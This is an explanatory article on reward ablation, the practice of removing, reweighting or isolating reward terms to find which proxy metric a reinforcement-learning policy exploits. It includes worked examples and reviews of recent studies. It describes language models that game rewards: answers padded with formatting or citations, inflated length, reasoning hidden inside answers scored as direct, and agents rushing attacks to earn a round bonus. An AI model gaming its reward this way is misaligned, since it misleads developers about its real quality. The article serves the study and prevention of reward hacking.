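# Reward ablation: removing reward terms to find which proxy metric a reinforcement-learning policy exploits

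## Rewards built from several measures, and how one of them gets exploited

Reward ablation is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Engineers usually build that score out of several measurements, and a trained system sometimes raises one of them in a way nobody intended. An experimenter can find out which one by removing or altering a single measurement, retraining the system and comparing the new behaviour with the old. Exploitation is hard to detect from the score alone, because the score rises whether the system is doing the job or gaming a measurement.

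### Policies, rewards and weighted sums

A reinforcement-learning system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it, without being shown the right action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In a chatbot, the policy is the neural network that writes the answers. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, explains the idea with a hypothetical video app. The app tracks which videos a user finishes or skips, picks the next one, and receives the user's watch-time as its reward. Over many trials, the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards choices that increase watch-time. If showing the same topic ten times in a row bores users and cuts watch-time, the policy will move away from doing so without an engineer having to write a rule against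 it.

The engineer does have to supply the reward, which is harder than it looks. People presumably open such an app to enjoy or learn something, but the app can't measure that directly. Watch-time is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that designers reward because it usually goes with what they want, which is called the true objective. Language model designers face the same problem. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that qualities such as truthfulness and safety have no simple algorithmic definition.

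One proxy is rarely enough. A self-driving car whose only reward is for avoiding collisions could get a perfect score by staying parked, so its designers add terms for progress, lane position, fuel use and so on. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + wₖ·rₖ

Each r is a reward term, a score that the designers compute separately, and each w is the weight they give it.

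*Train Long, Think Short* (Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) used a sum of this kind to train a language model to solve mathematics problems concisely. An automatic checker tests whether the final answer is correct. A length term rises in a straight line until the response reaches a target number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), then falls, reaching zero at twice the target. A format term rewards putting the reasoning and the answer inside separate tags. Models that write research reports may also be rewarded for citations. In *DR Tulu* (2025), one part of the citation reward is the fraction of cited identifiers that match a source the system holds. Another part comes from a second language model, which judges whether the cited text supports the claim. The second part is needed because a report could get full marks on the first by attaching genuine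 but irrelevant sources to every sentence.

The choice of weights can make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. In one of their settings, Hammoud and colleagues deliberately favoured brevity, with a weight of 0.3 on correctness and 0.6 on length. If each term has a maximum of 1 and formatting is ignored, a wrong answer of exactly the target length earns 0.6, while a correct answer twice that long earns 0.3. A term's numerical range matters as much as its weight, so a published weight means little without the range. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), on training models to write very long texts, warns that simple averaging lets a term with a larger scale, such as length or format, dominate the rest. Its remedy is to put the terms on a comparable scale before averaging them.

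Some rewards consist only of surface proxies. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a reward with four terms: length up to fifty words, the share of words that are distinct, a bonus for sentence-ending punctuation and a penalty for answers under five words. No term measures medical correctness, and the design relies on the model's earlier training for factual accuracy. An answer of fifty different words ending in a full stop gets the best possible score on every term, even if it is medically wrong.

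### How training finds the weak term

A reward can contain a perfectly good correctness term and still pay for the wrong thing. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) gives point values for a four-part reward on problems with numerical answers. The most an answer can earn is 7.5 points: 4.0 for correctness, 1.5 for well-formed tags, 1.0 for a marked solution and, by subtraction, 1.0 for visible steps. A number within 10% of the right one gets partial credit. Compare a correct answer that has no tags or step markers with a near miss that has all of them:

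| Reward term | Correct, no formatting | Near miss, full formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Well-formed tags | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Marked solution | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Visible steps | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.1 | 5.0 |

The near miss gets the higher reward. How this affects the policy depends on the training method. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If a group held only the two answers in the table, the average would be 4.55 and the standard deviation 0.45, so the near miss would score +1 and the correct answer −1. The update would therefore train the policy to prefer the tidy wrong number over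 the bare correct one.

That one comparison does not establish that a policy trained on these values goes wrong. A correct answer with full formatting earns all 7.5 points, so a policy that can manage both gets the most reward by doing so. The danger lies in problems the model cannot yet solve. If every answer in the group is equally wrong, the correctness term is the same for all of them and drops out when GRPO subtracts the average, leaving formatting as the only learning signal. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that surface features such as verbosity and formatting are easier to produce than better reasoning, so training shifts towards them.

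A term is exploited when the policy raises the term's score through behaviour that does not serve the true objective, or that damages it. Reward hacking means gaining reward through such terms while the true objective stalls or falls. The problem predates chatbots. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) recall a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course, and universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the ratings. Economists know this pattern as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

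In the typical case that Skalse and colleagues describe, the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Anyone watching only the training reward would miss the collapse. Catching it requires a held-out measure of quality, one that is never part of the reward and that stands in for the true objective when people compare policies. For the video app, this might be a survey that asks users a week later whether their time was well spent.

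### Why almost any term could be exploited

Skalse and colleagues asked when designers can prevent this by choosing terms that no policy can exploit, and their answer is discouraging.

Take two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under R₁, with later rewards perhaps counting for less, and J₂(π) for the same quantity under R₂. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

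J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite order. If R₁ is the proxy and R₂ the true reward, then going from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The table above gives an example. Suppose one policy always gives bare correct answers and another always gives well-formatted near misses. If the true objective is only to get the answer right, the four-part reward and the true objective are a hackable pair.

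The main theorem covers stochastic policies, which choose actions by probability, as language models generally do. Over the set of all such policies, every pair of reward functions is hackable, with two exceptions that are of little use to a designer: the two functions rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose a nontrivial proxy and a nontrivial true reward were unhackable. Then some policy would be best under both, and some policy would be worst under both. Consider a mixture that runs the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's value rises linearly under each reward, so under each reward we can grade any other policy by the λ of the mixture with the same value. Suppose a policy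 equals the 70% mixture on the proxy but only the 40% mixture on the true reward. The 55% mixture then scores lower than this policy on the proxy and higher on the true reward, which we assumed could not happen. Every policy must therefore get the same grade under both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way. For policies without a memory, the proof needs more geometry but uses the same linearity.

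The result still holds if one considers only policies that come close to the best possible score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It does not hold for finite sets of policies, where some safe and non-trivial proxy always exists. However, a plausible-looking proxy can still be hackable, even for a toy robot with three rooms to clean. The finite case also offers little reassurance because training a neural network is not a choice from a short list of policies.

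The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and no actual network can represent every possible policy, so it does not strictly show that the length term in a particular chatbot's reward is hackable. Still, some policy could nearly always exploit any given term. A single reward term is itself a reward function. It is not trivial, or it would have no effect on training, and it does not rank policies exactly as the designer would, or the other terms would be unnecessary. Asking whether each of five terms could be exploited therefore does not help an engineer find which one a misbehaving model is exploiting.

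A policy may not exploit a reward term even if the term is hackable. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts reversals that training is very unlikely to reach; they note that a system learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They cite experiments by Pan and co-workers, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found hacking in five. The definition could not have identified those five beforehand; that required training the policies and checking their behavior.

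### From ablating algorithms to ablating rewards

A trained policy's output can suggest which reward term caused a behavior, but it seldom settles the question. Suppose a model's answers grow from 200 words to 600 during training, under a reward that includes a term for length. The length term is the most obvious explanation, but the correctness term could have caused the growth on its own if longer working produces more correct answers, or longer answers may simply leave more room for citations. The same transcripts are consistent with all three explanations, so separating them requires training the model again with one thing changed.

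Engineers call this kind of experiment an ablation. The word comes from biology, where it means removing part of an organism to see what the part did. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied it to computer systems in the 1970s. In a well-known example from reinforcement learning, *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2018) combined six extensions of DQN, an algorithm that had learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Each extension had improved DQN on its own. Hessel and colleagues removed one extension at a time and trained each reduced version on 57 games to see what each extension contributed to the combination.

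Two of the six components were crucial. Removing either prioritized replay, which revisits the most instructive experiences more often, or multi-step learning, which looks several rewards ahead, sharply reduced median performance, and the full system beat either reduced version in 53 of the 57 games. Removing the dueling network, a change to the neural network's architecture, made no significant difference overall, but scores rose in some games and fell in others. Removing double Q-learning, which corrects over-optimistic estimates, also changed little. Hessel and colleagues suspected that the system was already limiting this optimism by confining its estimates to a fixed range. An ablation therefore measures what a part contributes when all the other parts are present, and a part that seems to contribute little in one combination may matter in another. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) repeated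 the exercise on smaller tasks, both adding components to DQN and removing them from the full system. The full combination again performed best overall, though removing a component sometimes improved the result.

None of these experiments changed the reward. In the Berkeley white paper, Gilbert and colleagues propose ablation studies on the reward function, selectively removing proxy metrics and observing the effect on the policy. They argue that this makes it easier to tell whether the policy is "hacking" a particular metric, or whether the metric plays an outsized role in what the policy has learned. They cite Rainbow for the method and add that designers should document the procedure.

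The analogy is sound, but the white paper passes quickly over one complication. Every version of Rainbow played for the same game reward, so the game score was a fair measure for all of them. Removing a reward term changes the measure itself. Without the tag term, the maximum of the 7.5-point reward above falls to 6.0, however the policy behaves. Comparing total rewards across the two training runs would be meaningless, so they have to be compared on a held-out measure. Gilbert and colleagues rightly ask for measurements of behaviour that are not included in the reward function.

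To find out how a policy would have behaved if training had never rewarded a particular term, the experimenter has to train a second policy under the same conditions but without that term, then compare the two. Removing the term only when scoring the finished policy doesn't change what the policy has learned. A model that learned to write 600-word answers because training rewarded length will keep writing them.

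## Removing one reward term and retraining

The most direct reward ablation removes the terms one at a time. An experimenter trains one policy on the full reward, then another for each term, with that term's weight set to zero. Each training configuration is an arm of the experiment, and engineers call the design leave-one-out. A reward with five terms needs six arms, or eighteen runs if the experimenter trains each arm three times to see how much results vary by chance.

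### Setting up the arms

The experimenter should choose the held-out measures before training starts, because a reward ablation produces many numbers, and someone who picks the measure afterwards can usually find one that supports a favourite explanation. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting the real quantities that motivated the reward, which for a network controller would include delays, lost packets and energy use.

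Training numbers can look healthy while an agent gets worse, as Verma (2026) shows in *What Broke & Why* with a search agent trained on five reward terms. The agent, a language model with a search tool, earned reward for a correct answer and for grounding the answer in the retrieved text. It lost reward for tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. It answered an average of 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right at around step 500, but only 19.9% by step 1,000. By then, the training score had climbed to about 0.50, grounding was near 88%, and the agent was making about one query per question.

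Verma first suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off, but the collapse came back after the limit was doubled. Verma then blamed the additive reward, in which each behaviour term pays out whether or not the answer is correct. That may well be right, but the run doesn't show which of the four behaviour terms caused the collapse. The high grounding score and the low query count point to different terms. Leave-one-out retraining, which removes one term at a time, could separate their effects.

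Accuracy alone is also too narrow a held-out measure. As Verma points out, two agents can have the same accuracy when one searches for its answers and the other guesses from memory, but only the first will cope with facts it hasn't memorized. The held-out set should therefore include measures of behaviour, such as how often the agent searches and whether it rewrites a query that failed. Verma later added several such measures to the reward, so they were no longer held out.

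The full-reward arm comes next, and it has to show the problem, since an ablation can't explain a failure that never occurred. The experimenter should also score the starting model. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, distinguishes hacking already present in the starting model, which training fails to correct, from hacking that training creates. If the starting model already pads its answers, the padding may persist no matter which terms are removed, and without a baseline the experimenter could wrongly rule out the term that rewards it.

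For the other arms, setting the term's weight to zero is better than deleting the code that computes it, because the training program can then keep recording the term's score without using it. Everything else should stay the same: the starting checkpoint, the training prompts, the number of steps, the learning rate and the seeds. Each arm should begin from the original model, because continuing from the full-reward policy would instead test whether a learned habit fades.

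Under GRPO, removing a term also strengthens the others, because the method divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that within a typical group the correctness and citation terms are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. Their sum then has a standard deviation of 0.5. An answer that is 0.3 above average on correctness and average on citations gets an advantage of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Without the citation term, it gets 0.3/0.3 = 1.0, which is two-thirds larger. This rescaling is part of the effect of removing a term, but it alone may make an ablated arm learn faster.

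The result of removing a term also applies only to the version of the reward it was removed from. *FC-SWE* (2026), a paper on training software-engineering agents, reports an ablation that removed certain penalties from a version of the reward that gave every attempt in a chain the same final outcome. The paper acknowledges that this does not isolate the penalties' effect under its main reward, which scores each attempt separately.

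After training, the experimenter runs every policy on the same test prompts and scores it on every reward term, including the one left out of its training, and on every held-out measure. The comparison should cover matched training steps as well as each arm's best checkpoint, because exploitation tends to grow with training and a table of best checkpoints can leave out the period when it happens. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested a method that hides a fraction of the grading criteria during training, with fractions from 20% to 60%. At their best checkpoints, all the runs scored between 30.6% and 31.5% on the trusted held-out evaluation, compared with 31.2% for ordinary training. The runs differed later, in how well they held their scores as training continued.

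### A worked example with four policies

Suppose a team is training a model to answer research questions, and training can produce only four policies. The table gives each policy's average scores. True quality is the rating from expert readers, which is not part of the reward.

| Policy | Correctness | Citations | Brevity | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: balanced | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
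| B: citation-stuffed | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C: terse | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| D: plain | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The team rewards correctness plus citations, weighted equally, and leaves brevity out for now. Policy A earns 1.20, B earns 1.50, C earns 0.65 and D earns 1.05. Training therefore selects B, which attaches sources to everything and gets half its answers right. The expert readers score B at 0.40.

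The team sets the citation weight to zero and retrains. With only correctness rewarded, D has the highest reward, at 0.75. The citation score falls from 1.00 to 0.30 and true quality rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The citation-stuffed policy had been raising its citation score by making its answers worse, so it was exploiting the citation term.

The experiment found the fault but did not produce the best policy, because the experts prefer A, which cites moderately, and neither arm selects it. Permanently dropping the citation term would give the team a better model than B, but it would cite less than its readers want. Repairing the term may work better, for instance by checking whether each source supports its claim.

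Leave-one-out also requires an arm without the correctness term. Training on citations alone again selects B, with the same scores as before. Removing correctness doesn't change the outcome under this reward because the citation term is strong enough to determine it alone. Correctness still matters, because it is all that leads training to D once the citation term is removed.

### Reading the results

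The four basic patterns are these:

| Removed term's score | Other terms' scores | Held-out quality | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Any change | Rises | The term was exploited |
| Falls | No sharp rise | Falls | The term was useful |
| No change | No change | No change | The term was inert, or another term did the same job |
| Any change | One jumps | Falls | The term was a guard |

A guard term keeps a policy from exploiting another term. A penalty for long answers, for example, might stop a policy from padding its answers to collect citation points. Sometimes removing an exploited term brings no improvement because the policy starts exploiting another one, so a lack of improvement doesn't show that the removed term wasn't being exploited.

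Each reading depends on the held-out column, and a short argument shows why the reward terms can't replace it. Write r for the removed term, w for its positive weight and S for the weighted sum of the other terms. If training succeeds completely, the full-reward policy π maximizes S + w·r and the ablated policy π′ maximizes S alone. It follows that

S(π′) ≥ S(π), and S(π) + w·r(π) ≥ S(π′) + w·r(π′).

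Rearranging the second inequality and combining it with the first gives

w·[r(π) − r(π′)] ≥ S(π′) − S(π) ≥ 0.

The removed term's score therefore cannot rise, and the total of the remaining terms cannot fall. In the example, the citation score falls by 0.70 and correctness rises by 0.25, which is consistent with the inequality. The same inequality would hold even if citations had been the most valuable term in the reward. A fall in the removed term's score shows only that the term had been influencing the policy. The experimenter can use held-out quality to determine whether that influence was good or bad.

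Scoring both policies on the full reward is worse still. The full-reward policy has the highest full reward by construction, so B would score higher than D, 1.50 to 1.05. Real training doesn't find the exact maximum, and a removed term's score sometimes goes up after retraining. When that happens, the experimenter should suspect incomplete training or chance before looking for a deeper explanation.

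The table leaves some cases open. If the removed term's score falls and held-out quality stays the same, the policy had been earning points through behaviour that made no measurable difference to quality. That could be harmless exploitation, or the held-out measures may have missed a real benefit. For instance, human readers wouldn't notice missing tags around an answer, but a program that depends on those tags would fail.

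Conversely, removing a term can raise a quality score even when the policy was making a trade-off the designer wanted. A policy can earn a brevity bonus by leaving out useful detail, as the designer asked, and removing the bonus would then raise a quality score that ignores reading time. The held-out measures need to cover everything the designer wants, and someone should read the outputs to see how the policy earned the bonus.

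*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) reports a real case close to the exploitation pattern, in language-model agents that test Linux systems for security weaknesses. One reward counted only success. The other three added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, a cost term, or both. All four arms started from the same checkpoint and trained for 1,000 steps, with 100 held-out test runs every 100 steps. This design tests the round bonus both with and without the cost term.

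At step 1,000, the arm rewarded for success alone scored 83%, and the arm that added the round bonus scored 75%. The arms with the cost term scored 87% without the bonus and 79% with it. Agents trained with the bonus often tried a familiar attack in the first round, before they had seen any evidence that it would work. The paper suggests that these agents were optimizing the round count.

With 100 test runs per arm, the standard error of each difference is between five and six points, so neither eight-point gap would be convincing alone. Two gaps in the same direction, together with a visible change in behaviour, are stronger evidence. The experiment also confirms the warning about best checkpoints. At its selected checkpoint, the round-bonus arm without the cost term succeeded within 20 rounds in 90% of runs, against 88% for the success-only arm, so someone who looked only at those figures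 would have kept the bonus.

*OpenReward* (2025) trained a model to judge long answers with the help of tools, rewarding accurate judgments and suitable tool choices. Without the tool-choice term, the model wrote shorter responses, avoided the tools and judged less accurately, so the term had evidently been rewarding useful behaviour.

The guard pattern appears in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026), on models that can either reason at length or answer directly. The ablation removed the parts of the reward meant to prevent hacking. The remaining reward gave 2 points for a correct direct answer, 1 for a correct answer after reasoning, −1 for a wrong direct answer, and 0 for a wrong answer after reasoning. After a certain point in training, the direct answers became much longer and often contained verbs typical of reasoning. The model had learned to reason inside answers that were scored as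 direct.

### Five terms removed in turn

The fullest leave-one-out experiment among recent studies of tool use comes from Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*. They trained language models to complete tasks with 343 software tools, such as banking and calendar functions, running on 20 simulated services. Their reward has five terms:

- **Validity** (weight 0.5) checks whether each call names a real tool, supplies the required parameters and runs without error.
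- **Coverage** (0.5) is the share of the steps in a reference solution that the model completes in the right order.
- **Efficiency** (0.15) is a penalty for making too many calls.
- **Tool names** (0.2) is the share of the model's calls that use a tool from the reference solution.
- **Argument values** (0.1) checks whether the model filled in the right values, such as the correct account number.

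The designers added the efficiency penalty to address a weakness they had foreseen in the coverage reward. Coverage rewards the model for matching reference steps and doesn't penalize extra calls, so the model can raise its chances of a match by calling more tools. The penalty starts once the number of calls exceeds a budget of 1.5 times the reference number, which is six calls for a task with four reference calls.

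Abdelaziz and colleagues set each reward term to zero in turn and retrained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 350 GRPO steps each time. They compared the trained models on three benchmarks not used in the reward. BFCL Multi-Turn tests sequences of function calls, τ²-bench has the model help simulated customers, and T-Eval scores skills such as planning and retrieval separately.

| Arm | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
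|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Without efficiency | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Without tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| Without argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |

Removing the argument term, which has the smallest weight, raises BFCL Multi-Turn by 1.6 points and lowers τ²-bench to slightly below its score before training. Removing validity, one of the two heaviest terms, raises τ²-bench by 2.1 points and lowers the other two scores. Someone using only one benchmark could therefore conclude that either term is useful or harmful, depending on which benchmark they chose.

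Abdelaziz and colleagues attribute the BFCL gain to the model going back to making calls aggressively without the argument term, but they give no call counts for that arm. The explanation also fits the formula poorly, because the argument term averages over calls that match a reference step, so a surplus call that matches nothing doesn't lower it. The efficiency penalty, which does discourage surplus calls, was still in place.

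The ablation also includes an arm that keeps the efficiency penalty but removes the slack, so the penalty begins at the first call beyond the reference number. This arm scored 22.4, 25.5 and 78.6. Summed over the three benchmarks, it lost about 9 points against the full reward, while removing the penalty lost about 6, so by this measure the penalty without slack did more harm than no penalty. The paper's conclusion attributes the 9-point loss to removing the adaptive penalty, but that loss came from the arm without slack.

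The paper concludes that every component matters on at least one benchmark, but a term with no effect could easily meet that standard. If removing a term moved each of the three scores up or down at random, at least one would fall seven times in eight, and five such terms would all pass about half the time. The larger drops deserve more weight, but the paper gives little basis for judging them. In a separate test, Abdelaziz and colleagues generated the training data with a different model, and Qwen3-4B's BFCL score fell by 6.4 points. They describe the results of that test as within noise, and none of the five removals moved a BFCL score by more than 6.0 points.

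### Two terms removed from a model router

In *Atlas*, Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a router, which decides which larger model and which tool should handle each part of a question. The reward combined a format term, an outcome term for a correct final answer and a selection term that penalized poor choices of model. The selection term relied on GPT-4o's judgment, so a critic could suspect that the router had merely learned to copy GPT-4o's preferences. The researchers used an ablation to answer this objection.

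The full-reward router averaged 59.4% across ten benchmarks. Without the selection term the average fell to 56.3%, and without the format term it fell to 53.3%. The same model scored 36.4% before training, so most of the improvement didn't depend on GPT-4o's judgments. This is good evidence against the objection Wu and colleagues wanted to answer.

The ablation is less informative about how each term affected the router's behaviour. Wu and colleagues conclude that the selection term is an optional aid to efficiency, but they compare only accuracy. To support that conclusion, they would need the cost or number of model calls in each arm. They attribute the drop in accuracy in the other arm to malformed tool calls, which is plausible when training no longer rewards correct syntax, but they don't count the malformed calls. They didn't remove the outcome term, so the experiment covers only two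 of the three terms.

Some of the individual differences are also small in absolute terms. Removing the selection term lowered the router's score by 6.6 points on each of two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Both competitions have thirty problems, so the router solved two fewer in each.

### What would reveal an exploited term

In both studies, researchers removed terms to show that their rewards were well designed, which is also the purpose of most published reward ablations. A drop in the benchmark score supports the design, so the researchers have little reason to look further. Someone investigating reward hacking instead needs to find out how the full-reward policy was earning its reward.

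Removing a term is also more likely to lower benchmark scores if researchers tuned the reward on those benchmarks. Abdelaziz and colleagues chose a weight of 0.1 for the argument term because it improved the same three benchmarks that later appeared in the ablation, while much higher or lower weights didn't. The benchmarks therefore influenced the reward's design, although they were never part of the reward itself. Tuning didn't guarantee a drop on every benchmark, though. In describing the reward, the researchers say that the argument term consistently lifts all three benchmarks, but in the ablation, BFCL Multi-Turn improved without it.

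Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish a useful term from a guard, because quality falls when either is removed. For example, BFCL Multi-Turn fell by 4.0 points without the efficiency penalty, and the published table fits two explanations. The penalty may have been stopping the model from exploiting coverage, in which case removing it should keep the coverage score steady or raise it, and the number of calls should jump. Or it may simply have taught the model to plan better, in which case coverage should fall along with quality.

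Removing the validity term improved results on τ²-bench, which raises a similar question about whether the policy was exploiting that term. Validity is averaged over all the model's calls, so a model could raise it by adding easy look-ups that run correctly but do nothing for the customer. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be easy to check by comparing validity scores and counts of unnecessary look-ups with and without the term. The tool-name term can be exploited too, because a model that repeatedly calls one correct tool gets the full score. Counting repeated calls would show whether the policy learned to do this.

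In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find tools and then plan the order in which to use them. In their ablation, they measured the number of turns and the amount of text as well as success. Removing the reward term for planning lowered success on ToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, from 49.7% to 44.6%. It also lowered the average number of turns across two benchmarks from 3.76 to 3.52. Yue and colleagues suggest that the agent had begun making some calls before the information they needed was ready, which saves turns but causes failures. The drop in turns makes this explanation more credible than the drop in success alone would, and counting the premature calls would test it directly. The researchers don't report how the ablated policies score on the removed terms.

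These additions would take little compute compared with the training itself. Abdelaziz and colleagues already plot all five term scores at steps 0, 150 and 350 for the models they trained on the full reward. They could compute the same scores for the ablated policies, and count the calls in those policies' outputs, without further training runs.

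## Training on one term alone, changing its weight or replacing it

Removing a term shows how a policy behaves without it. An experimenter may also want to know what behaviour the term produces when it is the only reward, or whether it does harm only because its weight is too high. Some terms can't be removed. If a model's entire reward is a judge's score, setting that score to zero leaves nothing to train on.

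### One term on its own

The opposite of leave-one-out is to keep one term and set all other weights to zero. In the four-policy example, training on citations alone selects the citation-stuffed policy, and training on brevity alone would select the terse policy, which the expert readers rate lowest, at 0.35. If the policy trained on the full reward resembles one of these extremes, the matching term is the first to check for exploitation.

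A small open test trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, on 100 grade-school word problems, with instructions to put the final answer inside tags. When the reward counted only the tags, the share of properly tagged responses rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Accuracy had already dropped to 0.060 by step 20. One reason it never recovered is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every response has its tags and earns the same reward.

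Another run in the same test weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3. Format rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325, close to the 0.335 that the model reached when trained on accuracy alone. The format term, which ruined the model when it was the only reward, did no visible harm in the combined reward. Training on one term alone therefore shows what that term can make a policy do, but finding out whether the policy does so under the full reward requires removing the term or changing its weight. Each figure comes from one seed and 50 evaluation problems, which is enough to establish the collapse under format alone but not to distinguish 0.325 from 0.335.

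Rewarding format alone has also raised accuracy. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a format-only reward worked about as well as a correctness reward for about the first 15 steps of training on mathematics, but barely improved the model further even after 100 steps. Interconnects' newsletter article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* gives results for a larger model that already specialized in mathematics. Rewarding that model only for putting its answer in a box raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 19.8 points, compared with 24.6 points for rewarding correct answers. However, random rewards raised it by 15.8 points, so only about four points of the gain can be attributed to the format term itself. Other popular open models, such as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B, did not gain in this way from all of these rewards. The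 result of training on one term alone evidently depends a great deal on what the starting model can already do.

### Length as an unwritten term

Single-term training can also test for a term that nobody wrote into the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The model gives each answer one overall score, so there is no length term to remove. The score may still depend heavily on length, because people often preferred the longer answer in the training data.

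Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward peaks at the target length L, as does the length term that Hammoud and colleagues later used. Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains general questions with human ratings, Stack contains technical questions ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with machine-generated preferences.

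The researchers kept the usual method's KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy drifts from the starting model. They then reran the length-only arm without it. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained model won against the starting model and its average answer length in tokens.

| Data | Starting length | Reward model | Length only | Length only, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
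| WebGPT | 100 | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 53% (167) |
| Stack | 203 | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 58% (248) |
| RLCD | 59 | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 51% (163) |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets. On WebGPT, though, the length-only policy's answers were barely longer than the starting model's and still won 56% of the comparisons. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but won only 48%, so training had improved something other than length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the policy add description instead of repeating itself, since repetitive text would have taken it further from the starting model. On RLCD, dropping the penalty cut the win rate from 64% to 51%. A good part of the result from rewarding "length alone" may therefore come from a KL penalty the experimenter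 left in place.

Language models standing in for human annotators made the comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may favour long answers themselves. In another analysis, which did not use the simulated annotators, they sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward model's score had improved within each group. On WebGPT, the improvement within groups was only 2% of the total, so the policy had raised its reward almost entirely by writing longer answers. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit.

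Later work mostly supports the diagnosis. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reviews studies in which correcting for length improved the average benchmark score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. Correcting a popular automatic evaluation for length raised its agreement with a public chatbot leaderboard from 0.94 to 0.98. The review notes that all this evidence comes from chat models.

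Newer training methods have the same weakness, but the remedies have improved. Singhal and colleagues tried several interventions against length during training, and all of them lowered the reward model's score. Some stopped the model from learning. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chatbot benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales the rewards within each group raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the extra length was unnecessary, at least on that benchmark.

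### The same term at different weights

A weight sweep trains a policy at each of several weights for one term and keeps the rest of the reward fixed, whereas setting the weight to zero compares only two values. In the four-policy example, suppose the reward is correctness plus w times citations. The balanced policy A earns 0.70 + 0.50w, the citation-stuffed policy B earns 0.50 + 1.00w, and the plain policy D earns 0.75 + 0.30w. The terse policy C never earns the most. D earns the most when w is below 0.25, A when w is between 0.25 and 0.40, and B when w is above 0.40.

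| Citation weight | Policy selected | Correctness | Citations | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | D | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 to 0.40 | A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Above 0.40 | B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The team in the example used a weight of 1, and removing the term raised quality, which exposed the exploitation. If the team had started with a weight of 0.3, removing the term would have taken the team from A to D and lowered quality, and the team would have called the same term useful. Whether a term is exploited therefore depends on its weight and the rest of the reward. A team that drops the term after the first experiment misses the best available policy, which it could have reached by lowering the weight.

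Each switching point equals the correctness lost per point gained on citations. Going from A to B raises the citation score by 0.50 and lowers correctness by 0.20, a loss of 0.40 per point. B therefore earns more total reward than A at any citation weight above 0.40.

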